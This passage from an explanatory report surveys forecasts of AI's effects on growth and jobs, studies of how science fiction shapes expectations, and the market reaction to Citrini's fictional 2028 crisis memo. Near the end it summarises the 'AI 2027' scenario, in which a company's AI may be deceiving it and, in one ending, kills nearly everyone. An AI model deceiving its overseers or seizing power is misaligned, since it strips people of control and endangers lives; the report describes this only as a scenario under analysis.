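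| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025 and would fall even without AI as the population ages. For 2050, the economists expected 59.2 percent with slow AI progress and 55 percent with rapid progress. The 4.2-point difference equals about 11 million people in today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. Under rapid progress, the economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent, so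 they mostly imagined people leaving the labor force instead of looking for work.

The groups disagreed more about policy than about what would happen. The public and the economists made similar forecasts, but 57 percent of the public supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with only 14 percent of the economists.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast assumes that something happens, such as rapid AI progress. An unconditional forecast covers every possibility and allows for how likely each one is. For 2025–2029, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

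0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 percent

This matches the unconditional forecast, although medians don't combine exactly as averages do. If the economists doubled the probability of rapid progress to 28 percent and reduced the other probabilities in proportion, the result would rise only to 2.6 percent. If they kept the probability at 14 percent but expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30 percent, the result would be 6.2 percent. The result could therefore change much more if economists revised the growth they expect from rapid AI progress than if they revised its probability.

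But even an economist who held that second view might not have reported a high unconditional forecast, because the researchers asked for the 50th percentile, the figure that growth is as likely to exceed as to fall below. Someone who sees a 14 percent chance of 30 percent growth, and otherwise expects 2.0 or 2.6 percent, would give a 50th percentile of 2.6 percent. So the median forecast of 2.5 percent is compatible with a real chance of explosive growth.

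The conditional forecasts are much better evidence that most economists don't expect this scenario. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist saw only a one-in-ten chance that economic growth would exceed 5.5 percent a year in 2025–2029, or 7 percent in 2045–2049.

### Why so little economic change?

The economists put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent, yet their growth forecast was almost the same as the recent average of 2.4 percent. They expected somewhat more growth than official and private forecasters did. Eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

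In their written explanations, the economists most often pointed to delays like those with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of chips and energy, an aging population, falling immigration and trade wars. Some thought that if progress were rapid, social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce growth.

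Delays are a good explanation for the forecasts up to 2030. The growth question covers the five years to the start of 2030, while the descriptions of AI refer to the end of that year. Even with rapid progress, most of the growth period would be over before AI reached the abilities described.

The forecasts for 2045–2049 are harder to explain. By then, AI able to do most mental and physical work as cheaply as people would have existed for about fifteen years, yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent. Growth could be that low if a few weak links persisted, which the scenario allows because people still set the overall direction, or if laws kept machines out of many jobs. But growth models in which machines can do nearly everything usually give much higher figures unless something else is scarce.

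Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. The economists' income forecasts partly support this. With rapid progress, the growth rates they forecast would more than double output by 2050, but they expected median household income to rise by only about a quarter, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000. This gap could mean that owners of capital would receive nearly all the gains, or that participants extended each historical graph without checking whether the results were consistent.

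A second group of economists, in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered similar questions in February and March 2026. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main study, but their median growth forecast to 2030 was the same, at 2.5 percent. This fits the calculation above, but because the two groups were different people, the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind about AI without changing their growth forecast.

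The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variation in the economists' forecasts. For growth to 2030, different growth expectations for the same level of AI progress accounted for 16 percent of the variation, and different views about how likely each level was accounted for 0.3 percent. Almost all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

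The 0.3 percent partly follows from the economists' other answers. If people expect nearly the same growth whatever AI can do, their views on AI progress can't have much effect on their growth forecasts. Few economists in the sample expect enormous effects, which also keeps the figure low. Such expectations are more common among the AI experts, about a quarter of whom gave 10 percent or more as their middle forecast for yearly growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants with the highest growth forecasts often expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

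### What American adults expect

The Anthropic Institute's survey asked people five simpler questions instead of asking about growth. The polling company Morning Consult put them to 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and Korinek and colleagues entered the answers into the model behind their three scenarios.

In one question, respondents judged when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks "as well as a skilled professional", whether or not anyone used it that way. Twenty-four percent said AI could already build and maintain a working software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery on its own by then, while 40 percent thought it never would. Nineteen percent said AI would never write routine business emails as well as a professional,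 which suggests that some people know little about current systems or judge them very harshly.

The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. Korinek and colleagues converted this into a share of all work:

6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44

The 0.95 allows for office work that people will still do in person, and the 0.62 is the share of workers in cognitive jobs. The median respondent also thought people would use AI for 40 percent of what it could do, so AI would be involved in about 18 percent of all work. Respondents also estimated how much time AI saves, how often it works alone, and how long a displaced worker takes to find a job in a new occupation. The median estimate for that job search was about eight months, compared with three months for a normal one.

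The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030. In the median result, output in 2030 is 8.6 percent higher than without AI, growth reaches 5.3 percent a year and unemployment is 4.6 percent. The middle half of the output gains range from 3 to 19 percent. None of the respondents forecast these outcomes themselves.

An output gain of 8.6 percent by 2030 implies average growth of about 3.7 percent a year from 2025. The public in the Chicago study forecast 2.4 percent for the same period. The Anthropic Institute's survey was done later, which may explain some of the difference, but the difference in method probably matters more. People who expect AI to do many tasks don't necessarily work out what that would do to GDP, and when asked for a growth rate, they may base their answer on past growth.

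The higher figure is uncertain, however, because it assumes that eight tasks are a fair sample of office work. The survey also asked employed people how much of their working time would go to tasks that by 2030 AI could do about as well as they could. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent, compared with the 71 percent estimated from the eight tasks. Using 27 percent would reduce AI's share of all work from 18 to about 7 percent. The question about time savings may bias the estimate downward, because it asked about today's AI and the researchers applied the answers to 2030.

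### Forecasters who expect rapid change

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects much faster progress than most participants in the Chicago study. It regularly revises its forecasts for AI milestones such as the "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in August moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

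The change in November was much larger. According to the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

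The economists' 14 percent for rapid progress by the end of 2030 looks very low next to this forecast. The two forecasts don't describe exactly the same event, but the gap is too large for definitions to explain all of it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters follow the technology closely, but they are a few people who work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Their main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is important, but Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own research.

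These are also forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so someone could accept every date and still agree with the economists that growth would stay below 4 percent.

### How past forecasts have turned out

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July.

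Progress in programming has already overtaken part of the Chicago study's slow-progress scenario. In that scenario, AI does about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs at the end of 2030, but by late 2026 models could complete half of METR's test tasks that take a person about a week. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs, and the scenario also covers robots and creative work, but a probability of around 40 percent for slow progress now looks too high. The superforecasters, who did badly in Todd's scoring, gave slow progress the highest probability of any group.

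This record is a good reason to expect faster progress in AI than most of these groups did, but a much weaker reason to expect faster economic growth. Benchmarks mostly cover tasks with checkable answers, where AI is strongest. Revenue is a more direct measure of economic effects, but $100 billion is only about a third of 1 percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad or replaces other spending. Forecasters could therefore badly underestimate AI companies' sales and still be almost exactly right about growth.

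Cautious forecasts of growth and jobs have done well so far. In the richest countries, a forecast of unchanged growth would have been roughly right for 150 years. Vinge's claim in 1993 that technological unemployment had arrived was wrong. But these forecasts all covered periods before machines could do most jobs. Some recent warnings are too new to judge, such as Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

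In the Chicago study, Karger and colleagues also asked participants to forecast American output growth over 2026 and the annual revenue of the largest AI company at the end of that year. Once those figures are published, researchers can test more directly whether the people who were right about AI revenue were also right about growth.

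## Studies of how fiction shapes expectations

Surveys record what people expect of AI, but usually not where those expectations came from. Science fiction is an obvious candidate, since people had watched films about thinking machines for decades before they could talk to one. Finding the same expectation in films and among the public doesn't show that the films caused it. Researchers would also have to show that people would have expected something different without the films, and few studies try to do that.

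### Hopes and fears in 300 works

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people portray AI, sorted about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction by the hopes and fears they contained. They arrived at four pairs:

| Hope | Paired fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil every desire | Alienation: people who no longer need each other |
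| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines that turn against people |

In Cave and Dihal's account, a hope turns into its paired fear when people lose control of the machines. This explains the fear of uprising better than the fear of obsolescence. A machine that obeys its owner perfectly can give the owner a life of ease and still put everyone else out of work, so for obsolescence, ownership matters at least as much as control.

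The works are mostly in English and mostly from the 20th and 21st centuries, so the four pairs may not fit what people read and watch in China or India. A list of works also doesn't show how many people read or watched each one, or what they thought of it.

### Interviews with Hungarian students

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future and a very good one with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

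The students described bad futures easily, mostly through films. About a third just named a film, such as *The Matrix*, and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight denied that it had influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

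The students' good futures were much vaguer. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would wash the dishes as robot vacuums already clean the floor. Few could describe a society that worked differently from the present one.

But the students rarely took films as predictions. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most believed it greatly exaggerated real problems, and they placed its disasters 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfair to it.

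Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between vivid bad futures and vague good ones an "imagination gap", and blame it on a shortage of positive stories. The interviews are good evidence that people use films as examples, but weaker evidence that films cause the gap. One student pointed out that a disaster provides more of a plot than a contented society does, so people who had never seen a film might also find disasters easier to describe. The sample was also small, and the students were young and well educated.

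Work was only one of several themes. One student imagined robots doing everything and people feeling useless, as in the film *WALL-E*. Students talked more about job losses in the later interviews, when many had used ChatGPT and relied less on films. This suggests that using real AI has done more than fiction to make these students think about jobs, though news coverage of AI and jobs had also grown by then.

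### Viewing habits

In a larger study, *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. When asked what first came to mind about AI, 11 percent of respondents mentioned science fiction. Thirty-eight people mentioned job losses and 35 mentioned *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet, each about 2 percent of the sample.

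People who watched more science fiction in March did not become more or less supportive of AI by the autumn than those who watched less, once the researchers adjusted for age, education, politics and other differences. But people who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further toward support, on a five-point scale, than those who rarely followed it.

Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Frequent viewing was associated with growing support among people who also followed technology news, and with falling support among those who often talked about technology. These two combinations and a third, between following the news and talking about technology, together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in attitudes.

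The lack of an overall effect doesn't show that the films had no influence. Most viewers had been watching them for years before March 2020, so any influence could have already occurred and wouldn't appear as a change over six months. The researchers also counted all science fiction together, so the effects of portraying robots as friendly may have canceled out the effects of portraying them as murderous.

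Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked at a narrower kind of film in a 2018 study of American attitudes to autonomous weapons. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to these weapons. The study included an experiment, but this result is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which films people had seen. The films may have made people wary, or wary people may find such films more interesting.

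### Experiments with a robot film

Random assignment solves this problem. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films. One group saw *Robot and Frank*, about an aging jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. The other saw a film about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly afterward and again about two weeks later.

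Students who had seen the robot film scored a point higher on a five-point scale of how clear an idea they had of such robots, and the difference lasted. They were not measurably more willing to use one. The estimated effect on willingness was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that robots fitted their values better, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. But the study randomized only which film students watched. The later links are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, and someone who already liked robots might give high answers throughout. The gain in clarity may also be partly recall, since one item asked whether students could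 name chores a robot could do, and those who saw the film had just watched a robot do several.

Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw pictures of either menacing or helpful machines, along with text presenting AI as either a source of progress or a danger. Support for AI was highest when a helpful machine accompanied a hopeful text and lowest when a menacing one accompanied a frightening text. Fictional images can therefore shift attitudes at least briefly, and probably more when they match the accompanying text.

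None of these researchers asked people to forecast employment, wages or growth. The Chicago study and the Anthropic Institute's survey did include questions about the economy, but their published results don't relate the answers to what people read or watch. So there is very little direct evidence on whether fiction shapes economic expectations.

A better test would give some people a story about mass unemployment and others the same facts in a plain report, then ask both groups to forecast unemployment, immediately and some months later. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) go further and propose experiments in which people experience simulated future technologies. They acknowledge that people today may not react as users of the real technology would. This is a serious problem for predicting behavior, but it matters less when testing whether a story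 changes what people expect now.

### A memo from June 2028

In February 2026, a piece of fiction about jobs and growth reached a very large audience of investors, giving economists something like a natural experiment. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", on Sunday, February 22. It was written as a memo dated June 30, 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, called it "financial fiction". Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

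In the memo, the best AI agents are much smarter than almost all people at almost everything. Unemployment in the United States has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its peak of October 2026. Some companies fail because customers' agents always find the lowest price. DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, loses its business to dozens of cheap competitors that programmers have built with AI. But the slump comes mainly from a loop of lost spending:

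1. AI gets better and cheaper, so companies lay off office workers and use part of the savings to buy more AI.
2. The displaced workers spend less. Many take worse jobs, which pushes down pay there too. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.
3. People who still have office jobs save more, because they expect to be next.
4. Companies that sell to all these people lose sales, and they protect their profits by replacing more staff with AI.

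Most recessions eventually correct themselves. When builders have put up too many houses, for example, they stop building until people have bought the surplus. Citrini argues that a downturn caused by AI would have "no natural brake", because falling sales would make companies want more AI. New jobs wouldn't help much either, because AI could do most of those too.

In the memo, debt then makes things worse. Software companies default on loans they took out when their revenue looked safe. Life insurers hold some of those loans, so the losses reach ordinary savers. Investors also begin to doubt the $13 trillion of American home mortgages, which depend on borrowers keeping their incomes.

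Citrini's memo makes the first step look larger than its figures support. In the memo, white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending (spending on things people could do without), and a 2 percent fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if 2 percent of these workers stopped all such spending, the total would fall by only about 1.5 percent. The rest of the drop would have to come from job losses concentrated among the biggest spenders, or from people who still have jobs spending less out of fear.

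### Does lost spending cause a slump?

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman was "quite sure" that Citrini was wrong about this. He argued that if AI raises productivity, prices fall and other people have more to spend. He could not think of any technology that had disrupted an industry and caused a general slump while it was spreading. The 1990s technology boom caused a recession only when it ended.

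Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, made a related point from the national accounts, which count everything an economy produces as somebody's purchase, whether for consumption, investment, government use or export. Output therefore can't surge while total spending collapses. This is a decisive objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates. It is a weaker objection to the slump described in the memo, because output does eventually fall there, and the accounts also balance in a recession.

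In one of Citrini's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of it, and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices.

Suppose workers would have spent 90 percent of that money, or $27 million, and the people who now receive it spend only 60 percent, or $18 million. Consumption falls by $9 million and saving rises by the same amount. If other companies borrow the extra savings to build data centers, total spending stays the same. If nobody wants to invest the savings, sales fall, and the loop can begin.

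Citrini therefore has to assume that investment doesn't keep up with saving, and the memo does so without drawing attention to it. In the memo, the largest cloud companies keep spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers while the economy weakens. Wachter and Wachter's figures for the five largest spenders come to about $190 billion a quarter in 2026 and $270 billion a quarter in 2027. So investment in the story stays near its 2026 level while much income moves to people who save more of it.

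Krugman did see one way that AI could cause a recession. If the people and companies that lost out had large debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He saw no evidence of this. But much of Citrini's memo is about this possibility, and Krugman doesn't discuss its examples, which are loans to software companies and mortgages. He also writes that Citrini didn't stress the replacement of workers, although layoffs drive the memo's loop.

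Citadel Securities also doubted that companies would adopt AI fast enough. Job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier, and the share of people using AI daily at work looked stable. Rapid automation would also raise the price of computing until people became cheaper for some tasks. In April, the firm's Frank Flight repeated in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) that scarce computing and power would be the main constraint.

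This brake exists in principle but might not take effect soon. In the memo, an AI agent costs $200 a month and does the work of someone who earns $15,000 a month. At those prices, the agent would still be cheaper than the worker if computing became 70 times as expensive. However, Citrini invented the $200 figure, and a real agent working full time might cost far more.

Citadel Securities concluded that a lasting slump would require, among other things, "near-total labor substitution" and no response from governments. Those conditions are stricter than necessary, since American unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 without machines replacing anybody, because people and companies cut their spending together. But that slump also shows that governments and central banks can respond. The politicians in Citrini's memo are already debating payments to displaced workers, and Citrini gives little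 reason why these wouldn't restore much of the lost spending.

The memo's figures for June 2028 are close to those in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030. Labor receives 46 percent of output in the memo and 45 percent in the institute's scenario, and unemployment is 10 percent and 12 percent, respectively. Yet output in the institute's scenario is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, while Citrini describes a deep recession. The institute's model, like most growth models, assumes that businesses can sell whatever they produce. The two scenarios therefore differ mainly in whether the owners of machines return the income workers lose to the economy by spending or investing it.

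### The fall in share prices

On Monday, February 23, the day after Citrini published the memo, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 1.7 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that fiction had helped push the market down that week, perhaps for the first time.

Investors also had other news to consider. *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Trading Economics, 2026) recounts that President Trump had announced on Saturday that he would raise new tariffs from 10 to 15 percent, and that the European Parliament paused its approval of a trade deal. The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) attributed the fall to tariffs and to fear for companies that AI might undercut, and didn't mention the memo.

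The companies that fell most give mixed evidence. The table combines figures from Choe, Trading Economics and *Stock Market Update*:

| Company | Fall on February 23 | In the memo? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic tool for modernizing programs in COBOL, an old computer language |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | Anthropic tool for finding security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | A rival, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals |
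| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | None reported |
| Ares Management | 7.0% | No | Same as KKR |

The fall in American Express's shares is the best evidence of the memo's influence. Citrini had described it as the card company that AI would hit hardest, and Trading Economics linked the fall to research warning of mass unemployment. Shares in KKR and Ares, two investment firms with stakes in software companies, fell by similar amounts, although only KKR appears in the memo. Either both fell for another reason or investors applied Citrini's argument to Ares too.

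IBM alone accounted for roughly 200 of the 822 points the Dow lost, because the index gives more weight to companies with higher share prices. Anthropic's announcement caused IBM's fall, so TheStreet distinguishes the speculation in the memo from the product news of the same day.

The timing doesn't settle what caused the fall. Sosnick (2026) noted in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and rose briefly before it fell. The memo had been public since Sunday and the tariff increase since Saturday, so neither was new. Investors may have needed the morning to read a long memo, or may have reacted when they saw others selling.

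Investors were also already nervous about AI. On February 12, ten days before Citrini's memo, the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent as they sold shares in companies that AI might hurt, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. That fall was larger than the one after the memo.

Economists usually measure the effect of news with an event study, which compares share prices in a short period around an announcement with the prices expected without it. The method can't separate the effects of two announcements that arrive together. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies it to news about what AI agents can do, but doesn't report February 23 separately because that day overlaps too closely with the market's moves on February 24. The memo probably contributed to Monday's fall, but nobody can say even roughly how much.

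### The Martian invasion of 1938

Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on October 30, 1938, which told of a Martian invasion through fake news bulletins. He writes that thousands of Americans panicked, packing churches and fleeing their homes. He thinks the Depression and the threat of war had prepared them for bad news, just as tariffs and a possible attack on Iran had made investors uneasy in 2026.

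Historians dispute the story that Orson Welles's 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* caused a national panic. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow point to a telephone ratings survey of about 5,000 households that evening, which found only 2 percent listening to Welles. They argue that newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, built the story out of scattered anecdotes. A. Brad Schwartz read a large collection of letters that listeners wrote after the broadcast and found that some people had been terrified but few had fled. Some of the frightened had imagined a German attack or a natural disaster instead of Martians.

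The idea of a mass panic owes much to the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who estimated in 1940 that about six million people heard the program and more than a million of them were frightened. His figures came partly from a poll taken weeks later, after newspapers had widely reported a panic, and listeners who were frightened did not necessarily flee. Krugman's "thousands" is defensible as a count of people who were badly scared, but not of people who ran from their homes.

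The broadcast is still a useful comparison, though for a different reason from Krugman's. In 1938 a striking story caused some real alarm, and journalists exaggerated its effect. Journalists who report that a memo sank the stock market could easily be making the same mistake.

### Scenarios told as stories

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses a similar form. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Late in 2027 the company discovers that its best system may be deceiving it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and regains control of its AI. In the other, it races on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. "AI 2027" covers jobs and growth only briefly, whereas Citrini concentrates on what people do with their money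 and hardly discusses how AI improves.

Writing a story forces an author to connect parts of the economy that models usually treat separately. Citrini had to decide who lent money to software companies, where those lenders got the money, and what happens to tax revenue when wages fall. The Anthropic Institute's model has no banks or mortgages, so it can't produce a financial crisis however many people lose their jobs. Dates also make a story easier to check. Citrini placed the first wave of layoffs in early 2026, but American payroll data up to June show companies hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, with no general rise in layoffs.

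It is much harder to see which assumption matters most in a story than in a model. Korinek and colleagues could change how quickly investors build machines and see the average wage go from falling to rising. A reader of Citrini's memo can't find out whether the recession would still happen if shareholders spent a little more. The memo's numbers appear in invented news headlines, which look like data but don't come from any calculation.

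A detailed plot also becomes less likely quickly as steps are added. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent.

An opposite story can be just as convincing. Michael Bloch soon answered Citrini with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, a memo in the same format. It also assumes that AI continues to exceed expectations, but it ends in prosperity. The two memos can't both come true, and readers can't tell which is more likely from how vivid each one is.

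The AI Futures Project addressed some of these problems in AI 2027. The story's two endings show that the outcome depends on choices, and the project published separate forecasts and calculations that critics could examine. But both endings follow the same rapid progress up to 2027, so they don't show what happens if AI improves more slowly. The title also misled people. When the story came out, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, but thought a later date was more likely than not.
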